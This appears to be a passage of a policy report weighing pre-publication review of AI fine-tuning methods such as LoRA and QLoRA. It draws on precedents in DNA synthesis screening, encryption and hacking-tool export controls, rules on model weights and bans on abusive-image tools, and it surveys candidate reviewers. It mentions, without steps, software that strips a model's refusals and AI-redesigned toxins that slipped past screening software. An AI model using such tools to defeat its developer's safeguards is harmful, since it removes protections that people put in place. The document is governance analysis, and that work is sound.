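Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, came closest to being reviewed as a method. Scientists published the technique in 1973. The next year a group of leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments, and in 1975 scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. NIH turned these into guidelines in 1976. Any institution with NIH support that used the technique had to follow them, even for work with harmless organisms.

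NIH later exempted most routine experiments. After fifty years of experience, it has concluded that the technique a laboratory uses is a poor guide to the danger, and it now wants to stop using technique as the main trigger for oversight. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to cover all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research". According to a comparison that NIH (2026) published with the draft, the new rules would cover natural disease agents that the old guidelines missed, and genetically modified organisms only where there is a known or potential risk to human health.

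Even in 1976 NIH was regulating experiments that used recombinant DNA. It had no power to withdraw the method, which was already in print.

PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA millions of times, had no comparable review. Researchers at the company Cetus published it in 1985, and for years patents and the price of equipment were the main limits on its use. It soon became essential to medical testing, criminal forensics and most of genetics, but it helps anyone who wants to work on a pathogen. A reviewer in 1985 would have had as much trouble foreseeing its misuse as a reviewer of the LoRA paper would have had in 2021.

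CRISPR made gene editing much cheaper and easier. After scientists described CRISPR as an editing tool in 2012, the main public argument was about editing human embryos. In 2016 the US director of national intelligence listed genome editing among the threats from weapons of mass destruction, but by then laboratories around the world were using it. Governments responded mostly by restricting particular uses, such as starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

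In *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006), a National Academies committee led by Stanley Lemon and David Relman argued that lists of dangerous agents were too narrow, because new techniques could create threats that no list contained. The committee grouped techniques by what they let people do, such as create new biological variety, design molecules, manipulate living systems, or produce and deliver biological material.

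A method that makes AI models easier to modify would fit naturally into such a scheme, so someone who wants to review AI methods could cite it as support. But Lemon and Relman's committee did not recommend checking every new technique before publication. It wanted security agencies to have better scientific advice and to keep watching how technologies developed, and it favoured open exchange of scientific information as far as possible.

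### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

DNA synthesis is the enabling technique that governments have gone furthest to control. A machine builds DNA from a sequence stored on a computer, so a customer can order genetic material without handling the organism it came from. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus this way. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace private efforts to prevent misuse to that experiment. By the mid-2000s suppliers could choose to use software that compared orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms, and the US government issued guidance in 2010.

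Screening keeps the technique available but checks each purchase. The supplier looks at who the customer is and what they want to make, and can refuse a suspicious order. A researcher who wants a harmless gene has little more to do than some paperwork.

Voluntary screening of nucleic acid orders had serious gaps. In a 2023 test that the FBI knew about, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 flu virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. In 2024 a White House framework, summarised in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, made screening a condition of federal research funding, but the executive order of May 2025 required that framework to be revised too.

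The new U.S. DNA screening policy came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone spending federal life-science money will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers at first looked for dangerous sequences in stretches of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. NIST, a federal standards agency, will test the screening software by trying to get past it.

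The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in a customer's laboratory. These machines must not run any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

The system still does not cover private buyers. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening, and firms that screen carefully have complained of losing business to those that don't. NTI wants Congress to cover every supplier, and bills in both chambers would partly do this. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter from June, backs a legal requirement. Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers.

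Hopkins thinks that foreign suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids may adopt American screening rules to keep access to American customers, which would spread screening without a treaty (*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026). Wide coverage is still a goal, though. Monrad and colleagues hope that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and that 90% will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). They also want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through.

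Screening DNA orders helps with AI risks because it works regardless of which model an attacker used or how they fine-tuned it. Someone who uses QLoRA to get better advice about a virus may still need DNA to make it.

Microsoft scientists and their collaborators assessed a computational method before publishing it, and changed the release as a result. They found that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. They told the software's makers, who improved it, and waited until October 2025 to publish in *Science*. They left the most sensitive data with an outside organisation that vets people who ask for it. The delay was useful because the researchers had found a specific weakness and the people able to fix it were few and easy to reach.

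### Computational models

Biology's regulators have largely left software unregulated. The 2024 policy made its guidance on computational model research voluntary. A university could encourage its scientists to think about misuse, but the scientists didn't need approval for a model, unlike for a Category 1 experiment.

The 2026 policy is much stricter about experiments but still permits purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents. The rules apply only when someone proposes to make the design in a laboratory, or when the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern.

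According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the administration warned in its 2025 AI plan that AI could help malicious people make harmful pathogens. The White House nevertheless chose to set up a group to monitor the field. If biology's rules don't require advance approval for software that designs a virus, it would be odd to cite them as a precedent for requiring approval of software that saves memory.

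A supporter of reviewing methods could answer that the exemption is a mistake. Computational work is exempt because there is a later chance to intervene at the laboratory stage, but some AI harms have no such stage. Someone can fine-tune an image model to make deepfakes without a DNA supplier or a laboratory.

### How much carries over to fine-tuning

American rules on risky biology research are enforceable largely because universities need federal grants. The 2026 policy even requires institutions to report risky work that the government does not fund. A similar rule for AI could have covered QLoRA, which came from the University of Washington, but not LoRA, which came from Microsoft. Biology research in the private sector has the same gap, and the White House is still only exploring how to close it.

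Even after a biological method is fully published, suppliers can still refuse to sell the cells, reagents or DNA needed to use it. The closest counterpart in AI is a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers. The company can check the training data customers send, much as a DNA supplier can check the sequence a buyer orders. No company can do this when people fine-tune models at home with QLoRA, because they don't send their data to anyone.

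Benchtop synthesizers will soon have to screen the sequences that users want to make. Software can do this by comparing each sequence with a list of dangerous ones. A graphics card could not easily do similar screening, because it receives long series of matrix multiplications that look much the same whatever the user is training the model to do.

Research on dangerous pathogens also involves fewer people than AI research. It requires special laboratories and trained staff, so committees at a few universities can know about most of it. The 2025 suspensions stopped 40 projects, far fewer than the number of training methods that AI agents proposed in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Even with this smaller caseload, biology's committees have taken months to review projects.

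The 2024 policy's three conditions would need some changes to cover LoRA. LoRA involves no listed agent, unless regulators make a list of dangerous models, and the method by itself produces none of the harmful outcomes. Whether a criminal could misuse it with "only minor" modification depends on what counts as modification. A criminal could use the equations unchanged but would still have to supply a capable model and the right data.

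Probability is also a poor threshold for a general method. In biology, experts ask whether an experiment has a non-trivial chance of producing a more dangerous germ, and most experiments don't. But someone will almost certainly misuse any popular fine-tuning method, so every such method would meet the threshold.

The criteria fit a tool for defeating safeguards much better. The outcomes on the 2024 list include resistance to treatment and evasion of detection, and a program that strips a model's refusals similarly defeats a protection the developer added. Someone could also misuse the program without modifying it first.

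## What controls on encryption, hacking tools and abusive-image software show

Governments' attempts to control software are a closer precedent for reviewing fine-tuning methods than most examples from biology. Anyone can copy software for free, and in the United States source code may count as speech, which the Constitution protects from most censorship before publication.

### Encryption as a munition

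Encryption turns a readable message into one that only someone with the right key can read. Until late 1996, the US government classed most encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a lawsuit against these controls, the Ninth Circuit judges quoted an official's warning that terrorists and drug smugglers could also use encryption.

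Companies could usually get permission only for weak products, often with 40-bit keys. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A computer that tries a million a second can try them all in about 13 days, and each extra bit doubles the time.

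The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, because large companies obeyed them. They did much less to stop people who were determined to get it. The rules covered source code on a floppy disk but not the same code on paper, so in 1997 supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, printed its code in books, took the books abroad and scanned them.

The weak versions also remained a security risk long after the policy ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could force many websites and browsers to use the old export-grade keys.

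### Bernstein's four pages

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department told him he needed a licence for the academic paper, the source code and a set of instructions in plain English. It did not accept that the paper was exempt until June 1995, after he had sued.

Snuffle was partly a protest against how the rules defined encryption. The rules didn't cover one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint that is meant to be impossible to reverse. Bernstein thought this was absurd, because a programmer could easily build an encryption system around any public hash function, and Snuffle showed how. Its code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything until someone added one.

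LoRA poses a similar problem. A regulator who controls only the finished product misses the general method that makes it easy to build. But controlling the method means restricting a few pages of mathematics that are harmless on their own.

Two of the three judges sided with Bernstein. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the government was requiring a licence to publish those ideas. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide but could refer a case to the president, who had no deadline. No court could review the final decision. Some cryptographers had already begun to censor themselves.

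The ruling left room for a better-designed licensing scheme, which the judges said would need a short, fixed time limit and prompt review by a court. They also acknowledged that the government can sometimes stop a publication that would directly and immediately endanger the country, but the government hadn't argued that Snuffle would. They did not decide whether object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, has the same protection as source code.

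*Bernstein* is not binding precedent, though people often cite it as settling whether the First Amendment protects source code. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then loosened its encryption rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back without ruling again. That same month, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

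A compulsory review of fine-tuning papers would face the same objections in America, and they would probably be stronger than for a review of models, because a paper on adapters consists of equations and explanation that people can read, unlike a model's weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech at all, but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system for them. The constitutional problem is much smaller if a university or journal chooses to ask for a review.

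### Why the encryption controls fell away

By the late 1990s American companies were losing foreign sales because of the controls, since customers could buy strong encryption from suppliers elsewhere. Online shopping and banking also needed strong encryption. The government had moved civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1996, but exporters still needed a licence. New rules in 2000 removed that requirement for most commercial products and published source code.

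The Commerce Department's export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2011), later went further and removed published object code from its regulations if the matching source code was already public or the program was a mass-market product. Visual Compliance's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* reproduces the agency's reason, which was that anyone can download such software without restriction once it is public.

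US export rules still require at most an email to the government from anyone who publishes encryption source code. BIS guidance describes the code as outside the rules once the publisher has sent that notice. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* explains that the notice is required only for code that uses non-standard cryptography. A similar notice for new fine-tuning methods would burden researchers very little and would give model developers some warning if officials passed it on, but it wouldn't stop anyone from getting the method.

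### Hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries, 41 in 2015, that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to put under export controls. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to their lists. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) explains that the target was spyware of the kind that governments use against individuals.

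BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) was the American draft. It defined intrusion software in two steps. The software had to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and it also had to do at least one of these things:

- extract data, or change data belonging to the system or its user
- alter the normal running of a program so that the device carries out instructions from outside.

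That describes spyware well, but it also describes much of what defenders write to show that a flaw is real. The draft controlled products for creating, operating or delivering intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop such software, rather than controlling the software directly. BIS acknowledged that this would include penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weaknesses by attacking their own networks. It would also include proprietary research on vulnerabilities.

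Exporters would have needed a licence for every country but Canada, with almost no exceptions. BIS also planned to refuse licences by default for products that supported "zero-day" attacks, which exploit flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. American export law can treat showing technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States as an export, so a security company might have needed licences for conversations between employees in the same office.

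The draft could also have penalised careful researchers. Reporting a flaw privately to a foreign software company might have required a licence, while posting it online, where criminals would see it, would not, because published information is generally outside the export rules.

BIS received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register (2021), commenters complained mainly that the definitions covered too much, that the licences would burden legitimate business, and that the control on technology could cripple security research. The government went back to the other Wassenaar members and negotiated new wording instead of trying to fix its draft. The members published the new wording in December 2017.

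The new text narrowed the software controls to tools for "command and control", the means by which an operator directs intrusion software. It excluded products that only deliver basic updates and exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. BIS put these changes into a 2021 rule and added a licence exception that allows exports to most countries. An exporter can't use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a system without the owner's permission.

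This rule is much better, but it is not simple. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls the licence exception "highly fact-specific" and of limited use, because it depends on the product, the country and the kind of customer. BIS also postponed the rule until 7 March 2022 (Mohawk Global, *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March*, 2022), more than eight years after the original agreement. By comparison, a fine-tuning method can go from a paper to a popular library in weeks.

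The rule's survival doesn't show that it has stopped much spyware. It still doesn't cover published software, so anyone can download free hacking tools. In November 2021 BIS acted more directly against NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, by restricting what American companies could supply to it. Officials had to identify a company that sold spyware, which is easier than defining spyware in a way that excludes security research.

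A control on tools that strip a model's safeguards would have the same definition problem. A ban on any software that defeats safeguards would cover the tests that Muhamed and colleagues, Rosati and colleagues, and OpenAI ran for defensive reasons. One remedy, based on the 2017 exemptions, would be to exempt testing and the private reporting of weaknesses from the start.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

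In January 2025 the Biden administration applied export controls to AI models for the first time. The rule mostly concerned chips, but it also required licences to send the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to many countries (BIS, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework*, 2025).

The rule exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if their training had passed the limit. Each stronger open release would have freed some closed models from control. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid pointless burdens, but the developers of open models would have determined which closed models the rule covered.

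AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the text of the rule, which specified that controlled weights produced abroad stayed under control after someone fine-tuned or quantized them. Otherwise a company could have escaped the rule by storing the same model in 4 bits. The rule controlled the resulting weights, and nobody needed a licence to invent or share the technique.

Companies that wanted to run approved data centres abroad also faced a limit on fine-tuning. Outside the United States and its close allies, they could fine-tune a controlled model only if this took no more than 25% of the operations used in its original training. For a model at the control threshold of 10²⁶ operations, that is 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, about 60,000 times as many as the 70-billion-parameter fine-tuning job described earlier. Like the European Commission's threshold of a third, this limit would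 have restricted almost no one except companies rebuilding a model.

One condition did concern methods, requiring the data centres to protect "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as highly confidential information, to the same standard as the weights. This was a rule against theft, and a company could still publish its techniques. The guidelines for these data centres exempted the intentional publication of weights, data or code.

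Nobody found out how well the rule would have worked. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but on 13 May BIS told its staff not to enforce it, according to *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The Trump administration objected that the rule would stifle innovation, burden companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. None of these objections was about how the rule treated published weights. Commerce formally repealed the rule a year and a half later, according to Gayed (2026), *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

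American export policy has since concentrated on hardware. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new licence requirements, in force since 19 November, for data centres that rent significant amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Regulators can find a data centre at its address and check its list of customers. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models leaves out open-weight models.

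*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A published method is even harder to control than published weights, because a programmer who has read the paper can recreate the software.

### Tools built to make abusive images

Britain and the European Union have taken a different approach to software for making abusive images, by banning tools with a particular harmful purpose.

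The UK's Crime and Policing Bill contains an offence aimed at AI tools for making images of child sexual abuse. Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator" would carry a maximum sentence of five years. The definition includes programs and electronic files made or adapted for creating such images. The government introduced the bill in February 2025, and the House of Lords was still considering it in early 2026.

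An adapter trained on photographs of a victim clearly fits that definition. The image model it modifies doesn't, if the developer made that model for ordinary pictures, and neither does the LoRA method or the library used to train the adapter. Hard cases include a model fine-tuned for adult pornography that offenders also use to depict children. A prosecutor would then have to show what the model's maker adapted it for.

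Because possession is an offence, the police can bring charges when they find a file on a suspect's computer, even if they couldn't stop it from spreading and the suspect downloaded it from an anonymous forum years earlier. Possession offences suit adapters for this reason, but they help less with offenders whom the police never identify.

Possessing a manual on sexually abusing children is already a crime in Britain, and the bill also extends that offence to advice on using AI to make abuse images. The offence covers only instructions with such a narrow purpose, so a general tutorial on fine-tuning image models would remain legal, although an offender could learn the same steps from it.

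This strict law also hindered people working to prevent abuse. Creating an abuse image is illegal whatever the reason, so AI companies and child-protection charities couldn't safely test whether a model would produce one. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to let authorised organisations run these tests. Hacking-tool rules had needed a similar amendment eight years earlier.

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images, has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added it to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, for which companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

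The Act's general exemption for free and open-source AI systems doesn't extend to prohibited practices, so someone who offers a nudification system in Europe can't avoid the ban by publishing the code. Someone who publishes a training library still benefits from the exemption for open-source tools. An adapter file on its own may not count as an AI system, so the British definition seems better suited to the way people share these models.

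Regulators can act against a commercial nudification service through app stores, payment companies and advertising networks. They have much less leverage over a person who runs an open-weight image model at home. The ban will probably make such images less convenient to produce, but not hard. That could still prevent a good deal of harm, because many of the people who make them are casual users.

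### Purpose, object and distribution

The table compares how these rules dealt with published files.

| Rule | What it controls | Published files | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US encryption controls | Encryption software in general | Controlled online, exempt in print | Mostly lifted in 2000 |
| US draft on hacking tools, 2015 | Products and technology for intrusion software | Exempt | Abandoned after objections |
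| US rule on hacking tools, 2021 | A narrower set, with exemptions for defenders | Exempt | In force since March 2022 |
| US rule on model weights, 2025 | The most powerful closed models | Exempt | Dropped before most duties applied |
| UK bill on image generators | Tools made or adapted to create child abuse images | Covered | Too recent to judge |
| EU ban on nudification | AI systems for making abusive sexual images | Covered | In force since 2 December 2026 |

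American officials eventually exempted published code each time, either because of the courts or because they thought controlling it was pointless. The British and European measures cover published files, but only for tools with hardly any legitimate use. No rule in the table successfully restricts a general technique after publication.

The success of controls depended most on whether the software had a narrow purpose. Encryption controls met broad opposition because banks, shops and dissidents all needed encryption, whereas hardly anyone will defend an app that makes fake nude images of strangers. The 2025 rule on model weights is weaker evidence, because a new administration dropped it before it could be tested.

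A precise definition helps only if it also describes the harm. A lawyer could define LoRA exactly, but the definition would cover both legal assistants and models that generate abusive images, and inventors could avoid it by changing the mathematics slightly. The UK definition is less specific about the technology but describes the harm much more closely, so it would also apply to whatever replaces adapters.

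Enforcement is easiest where somebody sells, hosts or stores the restricted item. A few large websites distribute training libraries, and a government could order those sites to remove a library. But the companies and universities that already had copies would keep using them, and would have good reason to share them again.

Software that stops a model from refusing requests falls between these cases. Hosting sites could take it down or limit who downloads it, but security researchers have legitimate reasons to use it. The hacking-tool rules are therefore a better model for it than an outright ban on possession.

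## Who would do the assessing, and what they would ask

A review can change a release only if the reviewer sees the method beforehand, understands it well enough to judge it, and can get its inventors to act on the review. Eight kinds of reviewer are plausible, but none fully meets all three conditions.

| Reviewer | Sees before release | Knows most about | Can enforce | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
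| The method's authors | Everything | The method | Their own decisions | Authors who don't care |
| Conferences | Papers, often already online | Machine learning | Rejection of the paper | Hobbyists and software updates |
| University boards | Research plans | Harm to people in studies | A halt to the study | Companies and hobbyists |
| Funders | Grant proposals | The fields they fund | Loss of the grant | Anyone with other money |
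| Company review teams | Drafts, code and models | Their own products | The company's release | Everyone outside the company |
| Hosting sites | Usually nothing | Software and abuse reports | Removal or limited access | Files on other sites |
| Government institutes | Whatever developers share | Testing models | Little without new laws | Developers who don't volunteer |
| An international body | Whatever governments report | Depends on whom it hires | Whatever its members agree to | Non-members and secret projects |

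Conferences have the most experience with this kind of assessment, but they usually see a method too late to stop its release. Dettmers and colleagues put the QLoRA paper and code online in May 2023 and presented the work in December at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS allows such preprints so that authors can share ideas quickly and publicly establish when they had them. If the conference then rejects a paper, its authors lose some credit, but the method remains available to everyone.

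### The impact statements of 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the possible good and bad consequences of their work for society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest was "Not applicable", while OpenAI's statement for GPT-3 was 4,337 words.

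Authors whose work was furthest from any application wrote the least. The conference let them opt out if their work was very theoretical or too general to have a foreseeable use. About 10% of all authors did so, compared with 24% in optimization, the field that includes training algorithms, and 2% in applications.

For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos closely read 300 of the statements. Efficiency came up in 90 of them, mostly as a technical improvement. Only 17 discussed giving more people access to a technology, and these mainly treated it as a benefit. One team was pleased that its work would let researchers train very large models on volunteers' computers, a capability that Chan and colleagues later counted as part of the hazard.

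In one of the few exceptions, a team whose technique made it easier to create images warned that it could also lower the technical barrier to making harmful deepfakes. Authors can evidently foresee misuse when their method is close to a harmful application. Another team wrote that its method only improved on existing capabilities and was therefore unlikely to help anyone misuse them. That may well have been true, but almost any efficiency paper could include the same sentence.

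Ashurst and colleagues blame weak incentives for much of this. NeurIPS required authors to write a statement but set no standard for its quality. Ashurst and colleagues cite a small survey in which most authors had spent less than two hours on the statement and nearly half had spent less than one. The rules were also confusing. NeurIPS told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. It rejected four that year, according to Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

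One year with little guidance is not a fair test of what such statements could achieve. Three quarters of theory authors wrote one though many could have opted out, and a few teams used the unlimited space to examine misuse in detail.

### The checklist that replaced them

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement in 2021 and introduced a checklist. Authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and add a sentence or two of explanation. One question in the 2026 version is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. Answering "no" is not usually a reason for rejection, though leaving out the checklist is.

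The guidance on that question exempts most enabling techniques. NeurIPS asks authors to point out any direct path to harm, such as a better image generator that could make deepfakes, but says they need not mention that "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" could help people train deepfake generators faster. This exemption was already in its 2022 guidelines. LoRA fits the description well, yet people used it to make most of the deepfake models on Civitai. The 2026 guidance also lists "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML" as a way to reduce harm.

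The exemption makes sense, because if every paper on training had to mention deepfakes, authors would copy the same paragraph and reviewers would stop reading it. But the exemption also means nobody asks the inventors of a new adapter how much money it saves or who couldn't afford the work before.

Another question covers safeguards, but only for releasing models and data with a high risk of misuse. The conference's code of ethics does cover methods that expose a security flaw. Authors should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures, and this rule could apply to a paper on defeating a model's safeguards.

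NeurIPS would also limit how much an author could withhold. It expects a paper on a new algorithm to explain how to reproduce it, though it doesn't require code. An author could therefore follow a reviewer's advice to delay releasing a software library, but could not publish only a rough outline of the method.

Some papers get a second review from volunteer ethics specialists. NeurIPS (2026) asked each of them to take up to five papers, mainly ones that the ordinary reviewers had flagged. The ethics reviewers can recommend changes but can't reject papers. The programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds but rarely do. Giving every paper accepted in 2020 even one ethics review would have taken 380 volunteers, so some kind of flagging is unavoidable. But a technical reviewer who follows the checklist has no reason to flag a paper about saving memory.

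ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main conferences on language processing, based its checklist largely on the one from NeurIPS. It announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that it would start publishing the completed checklists with accepted papers, as NeurIPS does. Publication gives authors a reason to answer carefully and lets other researchers check years later whether the authors' predictions were accurate, which they couldn't do if the review were private.

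### What researchers say they would accept

Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers in autumn 2019 whether institutions in their field should practise "pre-publication review". Of the 524 who took part, 20% agreed strongly and 39% agreed somewhat, a total of 59%. The survey defined the term as a strong norm or policy, for work with some chance of adverse impacts, of holding discussions about the ethics of publication that are:

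- informed, meaning that the lead and senior authors take part
- substantive, meaning that the discussion lasts at least an hour
- serious, meaning that it can lead to real decisions, such as not publishing part of the work.

A laboratory could meet that definition with one long meeting. The definition doesn't require an outside expert or give anyone the power to overrule the authors, so the 59% isn't evidence that respondents support a review board. Hagendorff cites an earlier poll in which most researchers opposed letting journal editors reject papers over concerns about whether the findings were socially acceptable.

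The same survey suggests that researchers would resist withholding methods more than withholding models. While 84% thought authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. This helps the case for assessing only models. However, only 17% of the researchers invited took part, and they answered before LoRA existed, when few people could have fine-tuned a large language model at home.

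Respondents also rated, from 0 to 3, how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest. Scientific associations and a hypothetical intergovernmental research organisation scored above 2, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. The American and Chinese governments scored relatively low. An international scientific body might therefore get more cooperation than a national agency, although the survey had no questions about either kind of body reviewing papers.

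*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of researchers and practitioners in language processing. Of the 48 who completed it, 77% considered misuse somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Nearly a third did nothing to prevent misuse. Another 23% tried to choose tasks they considered hard to misuse, and only 37.5% felt positive about their institutions' support. The sample is small. People who worry about misuse were probably more likely to finish the survey, which makes the lack of action more striking.

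The team turned the answers into a checklist of eight questions. One is whether the authors have stated the intended use of their work. Four cover whether anyone could use the work for surveillance, military purposes, oppression or manipulation. The other three are whether the authors sought help in limiting misuse, had relevant ethics training and got approval from an ethics board.

The answer to all four questions about misuse would be yes for QLoRA, but it would also be yes for a word processor. A reviewer would learn more by asking how much easier the method makes each kind of misuse. Kaffee and colleagues also define dual use as the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent, and exclude work whose main use is harmful. A tool made only to remove refusals might fall outside that definition. The NeurIPS guidance would cover such a tool but exempts general methods.

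### University boards and funders

Most universities already have ethics boards, but these mainly protect people who take part in studies. If a team paid people to rate a chatbot, the board would review the raters' pay and consent, but it would not usually consider what others might do with the training method.

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review was an attempt to fill that gap. Its reviewers look at how a proposed AI project could affect society, including through misuse, and applicants to a Stanford grant programme can't receive the money until they have completed the review. According to Kaffee and colleagues, the researchers behind the scheme found that it influenced the proposals. Those researchers were assessing their own idea, but the result is plausible, since changing a plan is much easier than abandoning a finished paper.

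Reviewing a proposal is less suitable when a method's importance depends on how well it works. Hu and colleagues could not have told a funder before running their experiments that a rank of one or two would be enough for GPT-3. A funder could review the work again when the results arrive, as happens under American biology rules when an experiment produces something worrying.

Grant conditions also don't cover research that companies fund themselves. Conferences reach some of it. At NeurIPS in 2020, about 39% of accepted papers had at least one author from industry, including 6% with no academic authors. But a conference would have reviewed the LoRA tests that Thinking Machines published on its website only if the company had chosen to submit them.

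### Companies, hosting sites and governments

A company's own review team sees a method before outside assessors do and can stop its release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged the results of the worst-case tests before the company published gpt-oss, and the same group could presumably judge a training technique. Its members know the unpublished work and don't have to wait for a conference deadline. But the company has a commercial interest in the group's decision. It may want to publish a method to attract engineers, or call it dangerous to keep it from competitors, and outsiders would find it hard to tell what the motive was.

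Sites that host code and models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, generally see a file only when its author uploads it. They can still limit its spread, and they are the only candidate assessors that regularly deal with anonymous hobbyists. Their rules mostly concern purpose and behaviour. GitHub rewrote its policy in 2021 to allow security tools with both good and bad uses, but reserved the right to restrict any tool that people are using in an ongoing attack. Hugging Face lets uploaders require others to request access to a model.

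Civitai's decision in 2025 to remove deepfakes of real people shows that a site can act if it chooses to, but may act late. By then, the models used to make them had been downloaded millions of times, and the site couldn't take those copies back.

Government institutes have the best facilities for measuring what a method does. CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute could apply a new technique to several open-weight models and compare the results, which few universities could afford. They could also warn developers in confidence. But nobody is currently required to send them new methods, and they already have plenty of models to test. An international body, such as the research office in the draft treaty, would have the same problem on a larger scale, because it would depend on governments for information about their researchers' work.

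Dividing the job would probably work best. Authors know the method and can describe it with little effort. An employer or conference can check that their answers make sense, and a government institute can test the few methods that look unusual. Hosting sites can deal with tools whose authors never asked for a review.

### A short review form

All of these reviewers would need more specific questions than whether a method could cause harm. The form below and the verdicts that follow are only illustrations, and no institution uses the form. Authors should be able to complete it in the hour that Zhang and colleagues' definition requires.

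| Question | What a useful answer includes |
|---|---|
| How much does the method cut the cost? | The cost of the whole job, including data and labour, compared with the best existing method |
| Who could not do this before? | The hardware, money or skill that people no longer need |
| How specific is the use to harm? | The main legitimate uses and a rough idea of how common they are |
| What happens to known safeguards? | Results of the same safety tests before and after using the method |
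| What would people use instead? | Existing alternatives, and how soon someone else is likely to publish |
| Which release options would help? | Warnings, safer defaults, delay or early notice to model developers |

The form also needs a rule for turning answers into decisions, or authors could fill it in and carry on as before. The default is to publish. If ordinary use of a method weakens safeguards, the authors should add a warning or, preferably, change the software's default settings. If the method lets many more people modify capable models, they should tell the main developers of open-weight models a few weeks before publishing. Delaying release or restricting access makes sense only when the method's main use is harmful and people have no close substitute.

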